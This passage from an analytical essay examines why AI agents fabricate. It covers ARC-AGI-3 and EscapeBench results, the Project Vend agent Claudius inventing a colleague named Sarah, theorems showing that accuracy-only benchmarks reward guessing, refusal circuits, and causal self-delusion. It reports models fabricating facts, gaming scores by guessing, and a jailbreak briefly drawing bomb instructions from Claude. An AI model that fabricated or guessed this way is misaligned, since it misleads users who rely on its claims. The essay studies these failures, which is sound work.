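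They then wrote twenty new questions, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and made them harder by including two misleading objects instead of one. In one question, the right object for hammering in a nail was a saucepan, although a screwdriver is more closely associated with hammers. GPT-4o scored 85 per cent when the prompt told it to evaluate each object before choosing, less than one percentage point below the 100 people who took the same test. Without that instruction, it scored 12 to 14 points below them. GPT-3.5 scored far lower with or without the instruction.

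In a second experiment, Gjerde and colleagues added five more objects to each question. People and models both did worse, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above chance. A model trained mostly on text can therefore find a use that goes against the usual associations, at least when given a list of candidates. An agent in the middle of a long task usually has to notice for itself that an object might be useful.

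*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested that harder skill with text versions of escape-room games. A player moves between scenes, collects and combines objects, and applies them to things in the room. For example, the player might have to use a wooden stick as a lever to open a lid. An agent received a hint after fifty consecutive actions without progress. Before their first hint, the twelve models got through about 15 per cent of the key steps and tools on average, while people averaged 60 per cent. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got through 29 per cent. It needed about 690 actions to finish a game, compared with 258 for people.

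Part of the models' poor performance came from the scaffold. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o a running list of unsolved problems and made it propose uses for each new tool before acting, its progress before the first hint rose from 25 to 47 per cent, with no change to the model. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about agents in use now. The models did badly even though some of the solutions may have been in their training data, since the games build on escape rooms that were already online.

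### Games whose rules the player has to discover

An agent may also have to find out how everything works. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments with a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Four-year-olds experimented with the machine, worked out which blocks activated it and used them to turn it on. Language models received the children's observations as sentences and struggled to work out the rule. The comparison was not quite fair, because the models could not choose their own experiments.

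The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, lets the models act. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and then sees how the grid has changed. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The player learns from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win.

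The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also compared the games with each other, and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They keep most of the games private and deliberately made those different from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

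The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent for the level. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that the agent was slow as well as that it was lost.

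| Model and month (2026) | Scaffold | Games | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Standard | Private | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | Private | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | Public | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Keeps earlier reasoning | Public | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | Private | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Keeps earlier reasoning | Private | 99.9 |

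The scaffold makes so much difference because it determines what the model carries from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard version, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply. The other version, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

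OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard scaffold affected the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had to work out the game again at every move because its previous reasoning was gone. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves too.

Some press reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent as though both came from the same test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this error, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage. It also notes that with OpenAI's settings Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard scaffold. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's scaffold.

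That complaint matters more for comparing companies than for judging novelty. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in its ordinary products, so they were not written for these games. Better memory also does not explain the whole improvement. The same kind of change raised Sol's score to only 38.3 per cent, and that was on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. On the standard scaffold, Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol.

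*ARC-AGI-3* reports that one scaffold written for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what the models had seen. They report a score of 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but they measured it themselves on the public games and reran the low-scoring games with a second model.

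Scores have risen a little further since September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The ARC Prize Foundation also runs a competition, and on 4 December it announced that Tufa Labs had won with 72.56 per cent. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that its system finished 1.40 points behind. Competitors prepare their systems specifically for these games, so their scores measure something different from Astra's.

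Astra's results count against a strong version of the third premise, in which a model in an unfamiliar setting can rely only on what seems plausible. ARC Prize reproduces notes in which Astra had recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained the model on similar puzzles, but it still had to learn the rules of each private game by playing it.

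However, the games are easier than an office in two ways. They respond to every action, so a player with a wrong idea about a rule soon sees the error on the grid, and they contain all the information a player needs. Claudius could not have learned whether Andon Labs had an employee named Sarah just by being good at discovering rules. ARC Prize itself says that the games' fixed rules and goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The score also depends only on actions, so a model could win while writing false things in its notes.

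### Whether Claudius lacked an analogue or followed the wrong one

People have written so many emails to suppliers that some surely went to an office manager named Sarah. One objection to the third premise is therefore that Claudius may have followed a wrong analogue instead of lacking one.

If Claudius had no pattern to follow, it wrote something that sounded acceptable, and the details could have come from almost anywhere. If it followed a wrong pattern, text about human shop owners supplied strong and specific ones, and the only thing in the prompt to counter them was one statement that Claudius was digital.

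The cipher experiment shows that this kind of competition can happen. GPT-4 had everything it needed to decode the message but wrote a likelier sentence instead. That was a different model with a much simpler task, so the result makes the wrong-analogue reading credible but doesn't confirm it. The later inventions fit this reading well because they all share a theme, whereas a model filling a gap with anything plausible might just as well have blamed a server failure or a lost database entry. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one episode and people retold the funniest parts.

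The premise needs a measure of similarity to the training data that someone can apply before seeing the model's answer. Defenders of the premise could instead define an analogue as text that gives the right continuation. Text about human shopkeepers did not give Claudius the right continuation, so Claudius had no analogue by that definition, and the premise would hold on either reading. But if the model's error is the only evidence that an analogue was missing, no error could ever count against the premise.

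Anthropic or Andon Labs could test the two readings by replaying the conversation many times from just before Sarah's first appearance, independently varying how rare the situation is and how strongly the wording suggests a human shopkeeper. If Claudius lacked an analogue, fabrications should become more common as the situation gets rarer, whatever the wording, and their content should differ widely between replays. If Claudius followed the wrong analogue, the wording should matter more than the rarity. A very odd situation described in terms of servers and error messages would then produce few imaginary colleagues, while an ordinary one described in terms of owners and home offices would produce many.

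Both readings predict that training a model on more stories about software that runs shops would help, so doing this would not show which is correct. For the same reason, the better performance of newer models in the shop is no evidence for either reading.

The two readings also call for different precautions. If agents fabricate because nothing in their training resembles the situation, developers could try to make them detect unfamiliar input and stop. That would do little to prevent fabrication by an agent following a wrong analogue, because the input would look familiar.

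## Why a text predictor fills a gap instead of leaving it blank

Claudius could have abstained, whether it lacked a pattern to follow or followed the wrong one. People often write "I don't know", so a text predictor's training data contains plenty of examples of it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of why models guess instead of leaving a gap. Their *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, grew out of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work or used to work for OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining would lead to some fabrications even if every sentence in the training data were true. Later training could remove them, but developers judge their models mostly by tests on which guessing scores better than admitting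 ignorance.

One of their examples is the question "What does PGGB stand for?" In November 2025, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

### Recognising a true statement and producing one

A text predictor could avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random passages from accurate training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show why pretraining doesn't produce such a model.

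Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which they call "is-it-valid". Suppose every plausible text belongs either to a set V of valid texts or to a set E of errors. A judge sees one text at a time and has to say which set it belongs to. Half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from E.

Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every text a probability. It calls a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem connects the model's mistakes as a judge with its mistakes as a writer:

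G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

Here G is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and M is the share of texts it misjudges. |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose, for example, that the training data don't contain a person's birthday, and ignore abstention for now. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. With no reason to prefer any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore calls every date invalid, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the judge's test, so M is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives G ≥ 1 − 1/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, slightly above that minimum.

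The factor of two arises because the model can misjudge a text in two ways. If it gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, it will write that error at least that often, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judge's test. If it gives true statements too little probability, most of the lost probability goes to errors, provided the model is well calibrated.

In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala summarized the result roughly as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He then added that this can't be quite true, because a model could always answer that it doesn't know.

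The theorem helps explain why models invent birthdays but rarely misspell words, since only spelling follows patterns they can learn. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, uses pet photographs as an example. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of them will teach it to predict a pet's birthday, because there is no pattern to learn.

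### Why pretraining favours a guess

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration. To measure it, we find all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then add up their probabilities under the model and in the training source. The difference between the two totals is δ.

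Pretraining makes δ small because it minimises a loss, the average of −log p. If the model gave those texts too much probability in total, scaling them all down by the same factor would lower the loss, and training would tend to make that change. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to such a factor, so δ is zero when no rescaling would lower the loss.

The theorem doesn't constrain the model that always writes "I don't know", because that model is very badly calibrated. It gives all its probability to a sentence that makes up a small part of real writing, so δ is close to one and the bound rules nothing out. Pretraining would soon move the model away from this behaviour.

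A pretrained model learns to abstain about as often as the people who wrote its training text, and people mostly write about things they know. Someone who puts a date of birth in an obituary has usually checked it. The model learns that a date comes next, but for most people it has no source to check the date against.

According to the preprint, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. The preprint describes a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never fabricates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Later training can also make a real model less well calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

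### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how much fabrication to expect for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to fabricate at least about 20 per cent of birthdays.

The once-seen birthdays matter because they indicate how many birthdays the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a huge sample of text are about people whose birthdays appear only once in it, then about a fifth of the mentions in fresh text will be about people whose birthdays the sample doesn't contain. The model may still get the once-seen birthdays right, since it may have memorised them.

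The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

G ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/m is about half a percentage point. With a billion examples, the term with N takes off another half point, so 20 per cent becomes about 19 for a perfectly calibrated model. With only a million examples, that term is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8 per cent.

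The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the answer to an unseen question as if it were drawn at random after training. It can do this because the training data contain no information about that answer. No training method can predict such a draw better than chance.

The supplement also constructs an imaginary model that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every answer in its training data. For an unseen question, it abstains exactly as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated but still fabricates at a rate of about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Adding more admissions of ignorance to that data would not solve the problem, because a model can copy how often people abstain without abstaining on the questions it would get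 wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Fabrication rose roughly linearly with the share of once-seen facts, starting from about zero. They then deliberately worsened the calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total. This halved the fabrication rate in some cases, which fits the theorem, since only a calibrated model is bound by the minimum.

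Real models can fabricate much more often than the minimum rate. Most published articles appear many times in web pages, CVs and reference lists, so a model should have seen few of them only once in training. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database.

### What a guess is worth

Developers could in principle train the fabrications away after pretraining. The other half of the *Nature* article is about why they haven't fully done so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 per cent sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing is the better choice whenever there is any chance of being right.

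A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model is right with probability p, a guess earns this many points on average:

p − L(1 − p)

With p at 0.3 and L at 3, the expected score for guessing is 0.3 − 3 × 0.7, or −1.8. Abstaining scores zero in every row of the table, so guessing scores better on average only when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75 per cent when L is 3.

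| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for a guess at 30% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers out of ten, and an unhelpful "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing some fabrication might get 5 or 6. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. A broken repair and an honest report that the model couldn't find the fault both count as failures, so the same incentive to guess applies to the kind of work agents do.

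Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

When the models were told to make their best guess, with no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It got 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong, much like o4-mini. Its knowledge had not changed, so its earlier abstentions depended on what the situation appeared to reward.

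In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to four frontier models. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives the average score per question.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule unstated, with safeguard | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 1, stated, with safeguard |
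|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's plain accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have reason to leave it out. When wrong answers lost a point, the safeguard helped every model. Stating the penalty in the question raised all four scores even without the safeguard, so the models adjusted somewhat to the stakes.

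The four models didn't adjust enough to the stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Stating a penalty in the prompt can reduce guessing, but these models still overestimated how often they were right.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It didn't retrain any model, so the claim that years of pursuing high scores made models fabricate more is an inference. The inference is reasonable because developers do choose between models by their scores. Still, the experiment used short factual questions with one right answer, and users rarely tell a model how serious an error would be for them.

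Some critics reject the idea that better incentives could cure the problem. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, argues that hallucinations are a by-product of how the models are designed. The theorem leads to much the same conclusion for base models, because it derives the errors from the training objective. The disagreement is about how much later training can help. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 per cent of SimpleQA questions, which is evidence that it can help a good deal, though the model still answered a fifth of the questions wrongly.

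### Features that recognise a name

To abstain in the right places, a model needs an internal signal that separates what it can recall from what it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in small models from Google and Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing.

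Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features inside the models responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones. The song title "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name feature. The same features also distinguished known from unknown films, cities and athletes.

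Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features to see whether the answers would change. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the smallest model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could even refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but it made up an answer when they turned this feature up.

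The base model already had features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model that Google made from it. Pretraining on text had therefore produced some indication of what the model doesn't know, which later training apparently put to use.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default. When Claude is asked about someone it knows, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature switches the circuit off. When it is asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know, the circuit stays on and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

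The mechanism can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-entity feature may still switch off the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. A name the model only recognises can therefore be riskier than an unfamiliar one. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

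### A late correction to an early push

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models answer even if they carry signals of their ignorance. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on answerable and unanswerable questions from three collections. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed several documents, one of which was missing.

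A model's next-token probabilities come from scores, and Nguyen and colleagues read these scores just before the model wrote its first token. They made a list of tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then measured the margin between the two:

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

where z(answer) is the highest score of any token that begins an answer, and z(abstain) is the highest score of any token that begins an abstention. A positive margin means that the model is inclined to answer. For one unanswerable question, the model Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write in 97.6 per cent of cases.

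When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable question had the lower margin 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models therefore had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, the margin favoured an answer for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

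These models process text in layers, and the components of each layer add their outputs to a running total, so Nguyen and colleagues could work out how much each component contributed to the margin. To find the components that mattered, they gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed, and noted which ones resisted. In a typical model, about 5 per cent did.

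Components that promote an answer tend to sit in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Over roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, the running total of their effects moved towards answering, even for questions on which the model eventually abstained. After that, the total fell sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising for a while when it gave an unsupported answer. The late shift towards abstention was often too weak to prevent such an answer.

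Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced unsupported answers by about a third but raised needless abstentions from 32 to 41.5 per cent of answerable questions. Even a thousandfold increase didn't eliminate unsupported answers. By contrast, a tenfold increase in the answer-promoting components removed nearly all needless abstentions.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. To support this, they trained a small separate network to predict whether the model should answer, based on the contributions of the important components. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the sign of the margin, and it cut needless abstentions from 32 to 13 per cent. The components' contributions evidently contained useful information that was lost when the model added them up.

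The models behind the original 32 per cent figure declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, so they were bad at telling the two kinds apart as well as too eager to answer some questions. The small network was trained on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and it may have learned partly from the typical wording of each kind. It still helped on two new collections of questions, but the gain shrank from 12 points to about 7. The largest model in the study had 35 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in the biggest commercial systems.

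Anthropic saw a similar delay when a trick prompt got Claude to start giving instructions for a bomb. Features that favour grammatical and consistent text pushed Claude to finish its sentence, and it refused only after that. The text an agent has already written can therefore lead it further into an error.

### Whether an ungrounded model could still abstain

This work complicates the argument that missing grounding leads to fabrication. The program with a database and a calculator has no senses and no information about what gold looks like, but it can give the chemical symbol for gold and abstain on anything outside its list. OpenAI notes in its summary that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so when it gets a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate its confidence. Missing grounding may explain why a model has a gap in its knowledge, but explaining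 why it fills that gap requires incentives, or a signal too weak to stop the answer.

Defenders of the grounding argument can reply that an agent can abstain only if it can detect that a situation is new. The database program can check whether a question is on its list, but a shop agent has no such list, and its input may look familiar if it is following the wrong analogue. The features researchers have found respond to names, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that this kind of self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts. A feature that recognises names would do little to help an agent notice that it has never made a telephone call.

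It might even do harm, because Claudius dealt with Andon Labs constantly and so was familiar with the firm's name, but may have known almost nothing about its staff. Those are roughly the conditions under which the refusal circuit misfires in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody has looked for such a misfire in the Sarah episode, and Claudius ran on a different model.

The theorem on once-seen facts also covers a narrower range of situations than the five-step argument. It assumes that each question has a single right answer, effectively chosen at random, and that the questions come from the same source as the training data. Whether Andon Labs employs a Sarah is at least close to an arbitrary fact, but what Claudius was wearing is not. The preprint treats unfamiliar prompts, such as being asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, as a separate cause of error. It predicts more errors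 on such prompts but doesn't calculate how many.

The experiments are also limited to cases where somebody asks a question and "I don't know" is an available reply. Nobody had asked Claudius whom it had spoken to, and an agent that writes business messages makes dozens of small claims without ever being prompted to choose between answering and abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin before the first token of a reply, so their method would not detect a decision to invent a name halfway through a sentence.

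The two accounts are most alike where the preprint discusses why people bluff less in life than in exams. People learn the value of admitting uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks", where inventing a birthday soon leads to embarrassment. This resembles the claim that the world corrects an embodied agent, except that a penalty in a scoring rule could correct a model without a body. But a penalty works only on errors that somebody has thought to test for, and SimpleQA does not test whether a model falsely claims to be wearing a tie.

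## Causal grounding: learning from what others did, and going wrong when acting oneself

The argument's second premise is that predicting text leaves a model without causal grounding, the knowledge of what would change if one acted. A language model learns from records of what other people did and wrote. An agent built on it also acts, and its own words become part of its input. This change of role can lead even an excellent predictor to false conclusions.

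### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A café with an OPEN sign can illustrate all three. The staff switch the sign on when they arrive and off when they leave, and the café is open for 40 per cent of the hours in a week.

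At the level of association, a passer-by sees the lit sign and concludes that the café is almost certainly open. The notation is P(y|x), the probability of y given that we observe x. Here x is the sign being lit, y is the café being open, and the probability might be 0.98.

Someone who switches the sign on at a random hour, without looking inside, is intervening. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone makes x happen, regardless of what would normally cause x. Lighting the sign doesn't bring in staff, so this probability is only 0.4.

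A counterfactual question is about a particular past case. Yesterday at noon the sign was lit and the café was open. Would the café have been open if the bulb had failed? It almost certainly would have been, because the staff were already there. This answer uses what we know about that noon. If we instead switched the sign off at a random hour, we would learn nothing about whether the café was open, and the probability that it was would stay at 0.4.

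Records of the sign and the door can't settle the second question by themselves, because they would look the same if the switch for the sign also unlocked the door and called in the staff. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model given only P(y|x) cannot compute P(y|do(x)) without additional causal knowledge, however much data it has. The mathematics is sound, but text can contain causal knowledge as well as observations, so the result doesn't directly show that language models lack it.

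### A predictor that learns from its own guess

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out what happens when a model that has learned to predict an expert takes the expert's place. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show how the expert knew.

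Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that somebody opens. At first each location has a probability of one half. If the expert opens box 1, the model should infer that the prize is there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then updates its probabilities as it did for the expert, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have become just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention:

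P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. It arises because the expert's choices depended on where the prize was, while the model's choice does not. A plain predictor still treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

In this example, opening the box reveals the truth at once, but the delusion does more damage when feedback is weak. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines. The best paid out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert played the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model then imitated the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which machine was best. It settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of three runs when it treated its own plays as evidence, but came to favour the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions.

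Three runs are only a demonstration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose the model first plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss should reduce the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, and a self-deluded model treats its own play as if an expert had chosen it. It therefore raises the probability to 33 per cent, which is higher than before it played and lost.

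The same calculation can illustrate the invented colleague in Project Vend, with made-up numbers. Suppose that a contact named Sarah exists at a supplier with probability 0.1. People write "as Sarah confirmed" with probability 0.5 if she exists and 0.01 if she doesn't. Someone who reads the sentence in an email from an informed author should conclude:

P(Sarah exists | sentence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85

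A model that writes the sentence without any information about Sarah has learned nothing about her:

P(Sarah exists | do(sentence)) = 0.1

If the model doesn't distinguish the two cases, it continues the text as though Sarah were 85 per cent likely to exist. If it also counted a second mention of her as fresh evidence, the probability would rise above 99 per cent.

This model could be a perfect predictor, writing the sentence about 6 per cent of the time, as often as people do. But Sarah exists 85 per cent of the time when people write it and only 10 per cent of the time when the model does, because copying how often people say something doesn't copy their reasons for saying it.

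Ortega and colleagues apply the analysis to language models, in which both actions and observations are words. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that there are tacos, and returns to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks. They expect little harm when the conversation reveals what the model needs to know. The danger is greater when the conversation is ambiguous and the model can't collect more information. They didn't test a language model. A real one may partly learn to distinguish its own words from other people's, since a chat transcript marks who wrote each message.

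### Training a model to discount its own actions

The remedy is to treat past observations as evidence and past actions as interventions. At each step, the agent should choose its next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

where the a's are its actions and the o's are its observations. It then learns only from the effects of what it did. Ortega and colleagues compare this with the way the brain is thought to send a copy of each movement command to the senses, so that a person doesn't mistake her own movements for events outside her. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

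A neural network has no built-in do(a) operation, so developers would have to train it to distinguish its own actions from observations. For observations, they use ordinary prediction training: the model predicts what the environment will do next and is scored against what happens. For actions, the model predicts what the expert would do, picks an action from that prediction, and continues from there. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what he would have done in the same position, and the score depends on how much probability the model gave to that choice. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. The model's guesses are often wrong during this training, so it learns not to treat having made a guess as evidence that the guess is right.

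This procedure needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. A fixed archive of expert behaviour isn't enough, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such an archive as an open problem that more data would not solve. Pretraining text is an archive of this kind. Later training in which a model acts and receives results is closer to the remedy, but a score for the finished task may not show which of its statements the model should have discounted.

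The remedy requires a source of truth outside the model's own text, but not a body. It applies only after the model has acted. Self-delusion could explain how an invented Sarah persisted, but some other process must have led the model to invent her.

### The author a model infers

The hidden variable θ can stand for anything a writer knew or intended that the text doesn't state. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models infer what an author knows or intends from the text so far, and that these inferences shape what the models write next.

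Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each with ten statements. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. The articles did not state their author's type. Andreas trained a small network on them and could then read the author's type from the network's internal state after the fifth word or symbol with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type of author, 89 per cent of the statements the network produced were ones that such authors believed.

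Researchers had earlier found something similar in a real network trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons came to indicate whether a reviewer liked the product. Holding that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

When a model starts writing, the text has no particular author, and each word the model happens to pick narrows down who the author could be. In Andreas's example, a model has written "The best evidence that rutabegas are" and picks an unlikely next word, "sentient". To continue plausibly, it must write the rest of the text as someone who believes root vegetables are sentient would.

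Claudius's later messages fit this account, since the most likely author of a claim to have signed a contract in person is someone with a body and clothes. But models don't reliably keep writing as the same author. In an example Andreas quotes, GPT-3 writes that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that the mother always made it for them in childhood.

Andreas considers this ability useful because it lets a model write coherently as a particular kind of person. But coherence can be harmful when an agent has to agree with text that is false.

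### How one false statement leads to another

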